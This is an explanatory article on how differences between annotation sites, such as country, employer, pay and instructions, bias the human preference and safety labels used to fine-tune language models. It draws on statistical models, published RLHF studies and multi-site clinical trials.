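# Differences between annotation sites and the reliability of human preference data

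## How preference and safety labels are collected

A large language model first learns by predicting text, but this alone does not make it a good assistant. Developers therefore add a stage called fine-tuning, in which people called raters judge the model's responses and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they judged better. Raters are paid employees, contractors or workers on online platforms. A preference label records which of two or more responses a rater judged better, and sometimes by how much. A safety label records whether a rater judged a piece of content harmful, or how harmful they judged it.

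A developer may buy labels from a platform in the United States and a contractor in the Philippines, add some from its own staff, and combine them in one dataset. If these groups judge the same response differently, the difference may be a distortion that the developer should remove, or it may reflect what people in different places value. To tell which, the developer first needs to know how the labels were produced and what was done with them afterwards.

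### From one choice to a trained model

In an invented example, a user writes that her parents expect her to move home and look after them, and asks for help telling them she does not want to. The model produces two responses. Response A is a short script for saying no, and Response B suggests talking the matter through and looking for a compromise. A rater reads both and picks A. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) notes that every pairwise preference dataset contains at least a prompt, two responses and a mark for the preferred one. None of these identifies the rater, or the rater's country or employer.

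*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes the three steps of the best-documented method for training a model on such choices.

1. Raters wrote good answers themselves, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine model responses. (A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs.) On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.
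3. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Step 3 uses no new human labels, so the raters' choices affect the model only through the reward model's scores.

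Turning choices into scores takes a rule that links the two, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the script for saying no scores 2 and the compromise scores 1. The gap is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 raters in 100 will choose the script. Training works in reverse and finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 73 raters in 100 chose the script, the fitted gap is about 1.

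The formula has no term for the rater. If 73% of raters at one site choose A, 73% at another choose B, and the two sites supply equal numbers of labels, the fitted gap is zero. The reward model then scores the two responses equally, even though most raters at each site prefer one over the other.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train a language model directly on raters' choices, without a reward model. They calculate a response's score from how much more probable the fine-tuned model makes it than the starting model does, and use this score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Differences between sites therefore affect models trained this way too.

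Safety labels often apply to a single response. InstructGPT's raters answered yes or no to questions such as whether a response gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class. At first the team also asked whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected safety judgments as comparisons instead. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, they describe how raters tried to provoke the model into bad behavior (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful of two responses.

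Developers also use model-generated data, and *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes a growing reliance on it. A developer prompts a language model with written objectives and uses its output in place of raters' choices.

### What differs between sites

A site is a group of raters who share a country, employer, platform or project team, and therefore share influences on their labels. A site effect is a difference between sites in how they label the same items, which can be responses, pairs of responses or conversations. The region effect is the part of this difference associated with country or culture, and the institution effect is the part associated with the company, platform, training, pay or instructions. The two are hard to separate in practice because sites differ in several ways at once.

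Annotation sites differ in their raters' nationality, language, age and expertise, and in how the work is managed. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020) draws on the experience of more than 30 project managers at the financial data company Bloomberg. Crowd workers learn the task from written instructions on a platform, with little supervision. A vendor's staff can take on harder work because the client can monitor them closely. According to the guide, payment per transaction may encourage speed, while a flat rate combined with quality targets may encourage care. This is practitioners' advice, not a measurement, but Anthropic's project is consistent with it. Among its regular raters, those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) were paid per task, while those from the freelance platform Upwork could be paid by the hour. The two groups were similar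 in size, yet the MTurk raters usually produced 80–85% of a week's comparisons. The method of payment can therefore determine which raters supply most of the data, even if it doesn't change how any of them judge.

Instructions are a third difference, and they can change within a single project. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both instructions could rank the same two responses in opposite orders. Agreement also varies with the form of the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 69.00% of the time when asked about helpfulness alone and 66.53% when asked about safety alone, but only 61.65% when a single question covered both.

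Finally, sites may receive different items. In a crossed design, every site rates the same items, while in a nested design, each site rates only its own. Anthropic's collection was closer to nested, because a wider group of MTurk workers received mainly red-team tasks while the regular raters got the high-priority work. If one site labels 30% of its items unsafe and another labels 3%, but the first rated attempts to provoke the model and the second rated recipes, the gap can't be used to compare the raters. A direct comparison requires a crossed design, or at least some overlap in items.

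### What agreement measures

Projects usually check their labels by having two raters judge the same items and counting how often they match. Here are invented results for 100 responses:

| | Rater 2: safe | Rater 2: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: safe** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater 1: unsafe** | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is (85 + 5)/100, or 90%. That flatters the raters, because both call nearly everything safe and would often match by luck. Each uses "safe" 90% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters fill:

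$$\kappa = \frac{0.90-0.82}{1-0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The modest value is consistent with the table, where both raters called five responses unsafe out of the 15 that at least one of them did. For a choice between two responses, chance agreement is about 50%, so the 73% agreement typical of preference data corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.46.

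Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for mistakes that raters share. Suppose one project's lead tells raters that any mention of a drug dose is unsafe, while another's tells them that a dose with a warning is fine. Both teams could reach a kappa of 1 and still disagree with each other about every dose that comes with a warning. At least one team would then be wrong by the developer's intended definition, and nobody could detect the error from statistics computed within either team.

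Discussion also raises agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers comparing pairs of summaries agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs and 80% on the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, since a colleague can point out an error that others missed, but some may be conformity, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell how much. Both OpenAI and Anthropic ran chat channels in which researchers answered raters' questions about difficult cases.

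Low agreement can also be misleading. Bai and colleagues noticed that raters who brought up difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated responses.

### Four reasons why raters disagree

Return to the woman and her parents, and suppose that a second rater picks the compromise. There are four quite different explanations.

**Careless error.** The rater skimmed the text or clicked the wrong button. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate such mistakes from legitimate variation and cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. A close relative of carelessness is the answer from someone who has no opinion but must click something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026),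 also in a paper titled *Position*, found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent raters evidently lean in some direction and do not simply cancel out. (They may also hold different views from everybody else, in which case the filter removes opinions along with noise.)

Two raters may judge a response the same way but use the rating scale differently. Severity is a rater's tendency to give lower, or more "unsafe", ratings than others to the same items. Centrality is the habit of using only the middle of the scale. Severity has little effect on a forced choice between two responses, since a harsh rater marks down both, but centrality can still affect it. Anthropic's interface recorded the strength of each preference, and the team discarded every comparison with the weakest available strength, so raters who habitually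 pressed the middle buttons contributed less to the final data.

Raters may interpret the same question differently. When asked which response is more helpful, one may look for advice the user can act on and another for emotional support. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative, supportive or actionable. A rater who always reads it as "informative" can answer consistently on a retest, so consistency checks miss the problem. Detecting it requires tests of measurement invariance, which check whether a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it.

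Two raters who read carefully and understand "helpful" the same way can still disagree because their values differ. For example, one may believe that adult children owe their parents care, while the other does not.

The remedy for a disagreement between raters depends on its cause. A developer can discard errors, rescale ratings and rewrite ambiguous questions, but when raters hold different values, the developer has to decide whose view the model should follow. All four causes produce the same record, one mark for A and one for B, so the record doesn't show which remedy applies. Often only one rater labels a comparison, as with most of OpenAI's InstructGPT comparisons, and a single label cannot show disagreement.

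### Who the raters were

In 2022 both OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters in some detail.

| | OpenAI, InstructGPT | Anthropic, helpful and harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | About 30 regular raters, half from Upwork and half from MTurk, plus a wider MTurk group |
| Selection | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | Spot checks of how well raters wrote |
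| Guidance | Detailed written instructions | Largely the raters' own idea of "helpful" and "harmful" |
| Agreement | 72.6% between raters | About 63% between researchers and raters |

OpenAI measured how often raters agreed with one another, whereas Anthropic measured how often raters agreed with its own researchers, on about 320 comparisons that it suspected were a poor sample. Even if the measures matched, the cause of the gap between the two figures would be unclear. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, while Anthropic recruited its MTurk workers in the United States. The companies also differed in screening, guidance and items, so the effects of region and institution would be hard to separate.

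Anthropic tried MTurk's general and international workforce and found the data "considerably lower" in quality, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. The workers may have been careless, but the judgment may also have reflected what the researchers expected good conversation to look like.

To test its results with new raters, OpenAI hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. They also agreed with one another slightly more, at 77.3%, so screening does not seem to explain the agreement within the original group. Separately, reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of raters left out of training with 69.6%. The drop is small, but the left-out raters belonged to the same team and worked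 under the same instructions, and neither test measured the effect of changing the annotation site.

Chalkidis surveyed public documents on six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, up to GPT-5 in August 2025. Developers mostly explained the form of their preference labeling but gave limited information on how they selected and trained raters or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data. According to Xu and colleagues' summary of that survey, reporting on raters' backgrounds and training virtually stopped for major models after 2022.

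*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions on data acquisition, usage data and monitoring, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Training data was still among the topics companies disclosed least about.

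*Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) sets out a checklist for research papers that would also work for laboratories. It covers where the raters came from, what screening and training they had, whether they were paid, and how many judged each item. Without this information, an outsider cannot work out which sites supplied the labels behind a released model.

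## Why shared differences between sites do not average out

Pooling more labels from several sites evens out individual slips, but not the differences that raters at a site share. Misclicks toward A and misclicks toward B roughly cancel, and the balance improves as the dataset grows. But 50 raters whose team lead calls any mention of a drug dose unsafe all lean the same way, and hiring 50 more people under the same lead adds labels with the same lean.

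Medical statisticians worked out the arithmetic of this problem for patients who share a clinic, and it applies with little change to raters who share a site. But nobody has directly measured how similar the labels of preference raters who work together are, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. The worked examples below therefore use invented values unless a source is named.

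### The parts of a rating

Ratings on a scale, say from 1 to 5, are the easiest place to start. The rating that rater $k$ at site $j$ gives to item $i$ is a sum of five parts:

$$Y_{ijk} = q_i + s_j + t_{ij} + r_{jk} + e_{ijk}$$

The item's quality, $q_i$, is only the average rating it would receive across all the sites the developer might have hired. The site's overall severity or leniency is $s_j$, and its particular reaction to this item is $t_{ij}$. The rater's own severity is $r_{jk}$, and $e_{ijk}$ is momentary error. Suppose a response that refuses a request has a quality of 3.8. If a site marks everything down by 0.4 and refusals by a further 0.3, the expected rating there is 3.1. A rater at that site who is 0.2 more generous than her colleagues, and whose momentary error is −0.1, records 3.2.

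Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out a similar model without the site terms. They applied it to a dataset in which four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, error rates varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's log-odds scale) than between raters (0.30). When they counted only labels that the raters themselves later rejected, the pattern reversed, with 0.05 between items and 1.19 between raters. So the estimated variation between items and between raters depends on what the analyst takes to be the truth, and a rater who departs from the consensus may simply hold a consistent view of her own.

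### What 100 raters are worth

Suppose $S$ sites each supply $m$ raters, and every rater judges the same item once. Raters at one site share $s_j$ and $t_{ij}$, so averaging within the site does nothing to these two terms. Only the number of sites can shrink them. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the shared part and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance of everything else, the variance of the item's mean is

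$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_i) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Sm}$$

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the shared part as a fraction of the total, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2)$. Setting the total variance to 1 and collecting terms gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_i) = \frac{\rho}{S} + \frac{1-\rho}{Sm} = \frac{1}{Sm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

With $Sm$ independent raters, the variance would be $1/(Sm)$. The term in brackets, which statisticians call the design effect, is how many times larger the variance is because raters share sites.

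With two sites of 50 raters each and 5% of the variance between sites, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the 100 raters are as precise as about 29 independent ones (100/3.45). Hiring more raters at the same two sites soon adds little precision. As $m$ grows, the second term in the variance approaches zero, but the first stays at 0.05/2 = 0.025, the variance from 40 independent raters.

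| Sites | Raters per site | Total raters | Equivalent independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 29.0 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 69.0 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 83.3 |

A hundred people spread over 20 sites are worth more than twice as much as 10,000 people at two.

Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe a real trial that faced this ceiling. The planners wanted to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50%, and had 20 midwifery teams for each arm of the trial. Assigning women individually would have required 385 per arm. With an ICC of 0.005, they needed 22 women per team. With an ICC of 0.07, the top of the range in similar trials, no number of women per team would have been enough, and the smallest rise they could reliably detect was 12 percentage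 points. The ceiling is lower with fewer groups. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five groups per arm cannot reach the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation if the ICC is above 0.079.

Annotation projects often have fewer sites than that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work an example with 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and an ICC of 0.10, and find them worth about 48 independent raters. (Their own interest is in whether stressful working conditions shift raters' judgments, but the formula is the same whatever the raters share.)

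This matters more when the preference is close. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated how many judgments it takes to detect reliably that people prefer one model to another. A 55–45 preference needs 1,051 independent judgments. If all the judgments come from one group with an ICC of 0.001, no number of them is enough, because such a group can never be worth more than 1/0.001 = 1,000 independent judgments. A preference of about 82–18 needs 26 independent judgments, or 34 from one group with an ICC of 0.01. Lee also looked for clustering in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers, and found almost none. But that test grouped votes by prompt, so it could not detect similarity among people who share a country or an employer.

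Labeling more items does not average out a site's overall severity ($s_j$) either, because that severity affects every rating the site gives. The site's reactions to particular items ($t_{ij}$) do tend to average out over a large and varied set.

### What a comparison cancels

When each site rates both of the things being compared, its severity affects both equally and drops out of the difference. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) gives a hypothetical example in which ten clinics compare two groups of patients, with an ICC of 0.10. The design effect was 0.91 when every clinic contained both groups in similar proportions, so accounting for clinics slightly improved precision. It rose to 4.28 when each clinic contained only one group. However, the model assumes that the difference between the groups is the same in every clinic, so it leaves out $t_{ij}$.

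Preference labels have this protection built in. Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller she can take. Response A declines and refers her to a pharmacist, while Response B gives the dose with a warning. At a reference site, A scores 1 and B scores 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Other sites differ from it in one respect each:

| Site | Score of A (declines) | Score of B (answers) | Raters choosing B |
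|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Marks everything down by 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 73% |
| Stretches the scale twofold | 2 | 4 | 88% |
| Compresses the scale by half | 0.5 | 1 | 62% |
| Adds 2 points for declining | 3 | 2 | 27% |

If a site scores every response lower or higher by the same amount, its preference between two responses does not change. Stretching or compressing the scale changes how strong the preference looks, but not its direction. Giving a different weight to one feature, refusal in this example, reverses the choice.

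Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, build these distinctions into a model of pairwise choices by several judges, who may be people or language models. With one feature on which judges differ, it reduces to

$$\log\frac{P_k(A \succ B)}{P_k(B \succ A)} = \gamma_k(\mu_A-\mu_B) + u_k(v_A-v_B)$$

Here $\mu$ denotes the consensus scores, $\gamma_k$ is judge $k$'s stretch, $v$ holds the feature's values in the two responses, and $u_k$ is the extra weight judge $k$ places on that feature. There is no severity term because comparisons determine each judge's scores only up to an additive constant. A small $\gamma_k$ may reflect either a compressed scale or careless clicking, since both move the judge's choices closer to 50–50.

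Yu and colleagues give an example with three judges of computer code. An expert prefers a terse, correct answer to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two generalists prefer the polished one. When each judge contributes the same number of labels, the correct answer wins 30.6% of comparisons. More labels from the same panel only make the polished answer's lead more certain, which is the wrong result for a developer who wants working code.

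Stretch also matters when sites disagree. Suppose two sites supply equal numbers of labels and have preferences of the same underlying size, a gap of 1, in opposite directions. If the site that prefers A stretches its scale threefold, 95% of its raters choose A, compared with 27% at the other site. A then wins with 61% of the pooled labels, because raters at the site that prefers it choose more consistently.

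Differences in harshness between sites affect safety labels on single responses more than they affect comparisons. If 30% of raters at one site call a response unsafe, 54% will do so at a site that is harsher by 1 on the log-odds scale. The majority verdict then changes from safe to unsafe, even though both sites may rank all responses in the same order.

### How staffing can pick the winner

Now let two sites disagree about a pair of responses. At Site 1, 70% of raters prefer A, and at Site 2, 30% do. The developer combines their labels. If Site 1 supplies 60% of them, the share for A is

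$$0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.30 = 0.54$$

and if it supplies 40%, the share is

$$0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.30 = 0.46$$

The reward model scores A higher in one case and B higher in the other, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both. Collecting a million labels in the same proportions would produce the same two results with more confidence. This is a bias rather than a loss of precision, and it would remain even if all the labels were independent of each other.

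What counts is each site's share of the labels, not its share of the people, and the two can be far apart, as they were for Anthropic's MTurk raters. If two equal groups of raters split 70–30 and 30–70 on a question, one vote each would give a tie. With 80% of the labels from the first group, A gets 62%. (There is no evidence that Anthropic's two groups disagreed in this way.)

Staffing can reverse the result for a pair only if the majorities at the two sites prefer different responses. If 90% of raters at one site and 55% at the other prefer A, every mix of raters favors A, and staffing changes only the margin.

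A small margin can matter because training magnifies it. A share of 54% for A corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.16. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula for the policy that reinforcement learning would reach if it worked perfectly. In this formula, a reward gap of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by $e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the starting model produced A and B equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the odds become $e^{1.6}$, or about 5 to 1. When the trained model gives one of these two responses, it gives A 83% of the time under the 60/40 mix and 17% under the 40/60 mix. Real training does not reach this ideal, and a stronger penalty shrinks the effect.

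### Hidden context and the Borda count

Pooling has less obvious consequences when there are more than two responses. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's site and instructions are both hidden context. They proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a response beats another one picked at random. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points according to their place on each ballot.

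The fitted scores rank responses in the same order as their average win rates, because at the best fit each response's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins in total, so it also has more actual wins. A small penalty that keeps the scores finite changes the equation slightly but not the ranking.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a color. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

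| | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins, even though three of the five people rank blue first. If the two groups are sites that supply 40% and 60% of the labels, the reward model scores the smaller site's first choice highest. This happens only because the comparisons include green. Without green, blue beats red by three to two. The outcome therefore depends on which other responses the developer included, as well as on who rated them.

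Raters can exploit this. If the three who like blue falsely rank green above red, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, so blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count can give voters an incentive to misreport their preferences, and that preference learning can therefore do the same.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly each person feels. In an example from the same paper, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students who are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If, for illustration, 80% of students lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10, showing it brings an average gain of 1.2 units per student but wins only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when hidden context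 spreads people's valuations in the same way for every response. Differences between sites may not meet this condition, since annotators at one site may react strongly to refusals and hardly at all to anything else. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

The Borda result assumes that raters compare pairs drawn at random, that the data are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) dropped the last assumption. They studied reward models that score a response as a weighted sum of fixed features, which they argue is close to practice. Such a model can't change one response's score without changing others. They proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can then rank B above A even when every rater prefers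 A, and can reject a ranking that a majority supports on every pair. The proofs show that such cases exist but not how common they are. Even when sites agree on a pair, therefore, the trained model may rank it the other way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every way of training on pooled preferences amounts to some collective decision rule, whether or not the developer chose it.

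Siththaranjan and colleagues also looked for hidden context in Anthropic's public preference data, half of it labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Their reward model estimates a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, so they could calculate how much of the variation in scores the response itself explains. The figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but 0.53 for the two together. They then tested ordinary reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets. Because the two halves differ in their instructions and in the kinds of conversation they contain, these results apply to differences between sites only by analogy.

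### Why a nested design cannot separate sites from items

In a nested design, each site rates only its own items, so a developer cannot measure each site's effect from the data and then decide what to do about it. Suppose Site 1's ratings average 3.2 and Site 2's average 3.8. Site 1 may be harsher by 0.6, or its items may be worse by 0.6. Site 1 may even be more lenient by 0.4, with items that are worse by a full point. No analysis can show which explanation is correct, and this can be proved in four steps.

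1. Leave out the terms that average to zero. The expected rating of item $i$ at Site 1 is $q_i + s_1$.
2. Pick any number $c$. Add $c$ to Site 1's effect, and subtract $c$ from the quality of every item that Site 1 rated.
3. The expected rating of each of those items is now $(q_i - c) + (s_1 + c)$, which is still $q_i + s_1$. Site 2 rated none of them, so its expected ratings don't change either.
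4. The old and new values predict exactly the same data. However many ratings the developer collects, nothing in them favors one set of values over the other, and since $c$ could be any number, so could the difference between the sites.

Step 3 fails if both sites rate the same item, because subtracting $c$ from that item's quality would lower its expected rating at Site 2, and the data could contradict that. A crossed design, or even a few anchor items, therefore makes the sites comparable.

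The same argument applies to preference labels, although a site's constant severity cancels when its raters compare two responses. If Site 1's raters choose the refusal in 70% of their pairs and Site 2's raters do so in 30% of theirs, Site 1's raters may value caution more, or they may have received more dangerous prompts. We can't tell which from the choices alone, because the predicted choices stay the same if we add $c$ to the weight that Site 1 places on refusal and subtract $c$ from the merit of refusing in each of its pairs.

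Without overlap, a developer can still estimate the gap in severity between sites if it assigns items to them at random, because the items' average quality should then be about equal and the gap in average ratings estimates the gap in severity. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, relied partly on this assumption of equal quality in a study of a company's AI job interviewer. One reviewer scored recordings alone until May, when a stricter reviewer joined and took over about half of the work. On the same batches of recordings, their scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations. The stricter reviewer's arrival alone could therefore lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the raw scores did level off. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that the interviewer had improved by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. The adjustment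 requires that recordings went to reviewers without regard to difficulty and that each reviewer's severity stayed constant. The study compared two individuals rather than two sites, but a developer that changes contractors between model versions could also mistake a difference in severity for a change in quality.

A developer can compare two sites that have no items in common if a chain of shared items links them. If Site 1 shares items with Site 2, and Site 2 shares others with Site 3, the developer can compare Sites 1 and 3 through Site 2. Even a large dataset can lack such a chain. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for doctors, using a statistical model of examiner severity called the many-facet Rasch model. The full data formed one connected set. When the analysts used only two consecutive sittings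 of the exam, the marks fell into 19 separate sets, and they could not place examiners from different sets on one scale. Statistical software may still produce an estimate by assuming in advance that differences are probably small. As *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes of AI benchmarks with the same problem, this assumption makes the estimates more stable but adds no evidence about the missing comparison.

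Even when sites rate the same items, adding $c$ to every site's effect and subtracting it from every item's quality leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. A crossed design can therefore show that one site is 0.6 harsher than another, but not which of them has the right standard. If one site is a contractor in Manila and the other a platform in Ohio, the design also cannot show how much of that 0.6 comes from region and how much from institution. To separate the two, the developer needs sites with the same employer in different countries, or with different employers in the same country.

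## What multi-site clinical trials found about site effects

Few hospitals can recruit enough patients for a large drug trial, so medicine has long pooled measurements from many sites. Psychiatric trials resemble preference labeling most closely because their main outcome is often a score an interviewer gives after talking to the patient. Interviewers at different hospitals may score the same patient differently, and trial designers try to set up the comparison so that these differences cancel out. Researchers who pool brain scans have a related problem and usually correct the measurements afterwards. Neither group worked with language models, so their findings apply to preference and safety labels only by analogy.

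### Why trials randomize within each site

An invented trial compares a drug for depression with a placebo, an inactive pill. Higher scores mean worse depression. If one careful interviewer scored everybody at the end, patients on the drug would average 12 and patients on placebo 15. Site 1's interviewers score this way, but Site 2's add 4 points to every patient. Each arm of the trial has 100 patients, and the result depends on where they are:

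| Site 1 (drug / placebo) | Site 2 (drug / placebo) | Drug average | Placebo average | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 3.0 |
| 80 / 20 | 20 / 80 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 5.4 |
| 20 / 80 | 80 / 20 | 15.2 | 15.8 | 0.6 |

When each site has equal numbers from each arm, Site 2's extra points raise both averages by 2, and the measured benefit stays at its true value of 3. The other two splits nearly double it or nearly erase it. A single randomization list for the whole trial would balance the arms on average, but a small site could still end up with mostly drug patients by chance. ICH, which drafts common guidance for drug regulators, therefore recommends a separate list for each site. Its *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* also advises accounting for site in the analysis whenever the randomization did.

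Randomizing within sites removes only shifts that affect both arms equally. An interviewer who knows which patients took the drug may score them more favorably, so ICH recommends that neither patients nor staff know who received it.

A site's strictness cancels out in preference labels, which compare two responses, but not in safety labels on single responses. A developer comparing how often two models give unsafe answers can get similar protection against differences in strictness by sending each site responses from both models in the same proportions.

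### When a drug works at some sites and not at others

A treatment-by-site interaction is a difference between sites in the effect of the treatment. If a drug beats placebo by 5 points at one hospital and by 1 point at another, the interaction is quantitative, because only the size of the benefit changes. If placebo does better at one of the hospitals, the interaction is qualitative. Two annotation sites whose majorities prefer different responses have a qualitative interaction, and comparing within sites does not remove it.

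ICH allows analysts to estimate the average effect first, without a term for the treatment-by-site interaction. *Quantitative Evaluation of the Methods to Deal with the Treatment-by-Centre Interaction* (Sohzu, Omori and Yoshimura, 2001) describes this as a departure from the conventional practice of testing for an interaction beforehand. If the drug appears to work, analysts should then compare its effects across sites. If the effects differ, they should look for an explanation in how the sites ran the trial or which patients they enrolled. If they find none, they should check whether the conclusion holds when the sites are weighted differently. An unexplained reversal may call for another trial.

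The usual test for whether a treatment's effect differs between sites easily misses real differences. With two equal sites, the estimated difference between their treatment effects has four times the variance of the estimated average effect. A trial just large enough to detect an average benefit of 3 points would need four times as many patients to detect a 3-point difference between the sites. A developer who finds no significant difference between annotation sites therefore has only weak evidence that they agree.

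A trial of balovaptan, a drug for autism, shows how hard these patterns are to interpret. *Large multicenter randomized trials in autism* compares 12 sites that had trained for an earlier balovaptan trial with 18 that had not. At the experienced sites, participants gained 5.65 points on a scale of everyday behavior with the drug and 5.07 with placebo. At the other sites, they gained 3.38 with the drug and 7.43 with placebo, so placebo did better by about 4 points. The two groups of sites differed even though all raters had received central training and the poor performers had received more. But individual scores varied widely. If the roughly 90 participants in each group of sites were split evenly between drug and placebo, the drug's effect differed between the groups by only about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce.

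Even a real interaction may have little to do with the site itself. ICH's *General Principles for Planning and Design of Multi-Regional Clinical Trials* (2017) gives the example of a drug that works better in severe disease. If one region enrolls sicker patients, the drug appears to work better there, even though equally ill patients would benefit equally in any region. Similarly, two annotation sites might disagree because one hired mostly students and the other mostly parents.

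### Site interviewers and centralized raters

Trials usually admit only patients whose symptom score is above a cutoff, and sites are under pressure to enroll enough patients. *Innovations in Clinical Research Design and Conduct in Psychiatry* describes how staff may inflate the scores of patients who fall just short, deliberately or not. Suppose a patient who should score 15 gets 19, which is enough to enter, and 14 at the end. Her recorded improvement is 5 points, but her real improvement is 1. If staff don't know who will get the drug, inflation affects both arms equally and doesn't bias the comparison. But it admits patients too mildly ill to benefit much, which makes it harder to detect that a drug works.

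One remedy is to have centralized raters, who have no stake in enrollment, interview patients by video or telephone. *The use of videoconferencing with patients with psychosis* estimates that 8 to 10 centralized raters could replace the 60 to 75 raters in a 30-site trial, and a group that small could be trained far more strictly.

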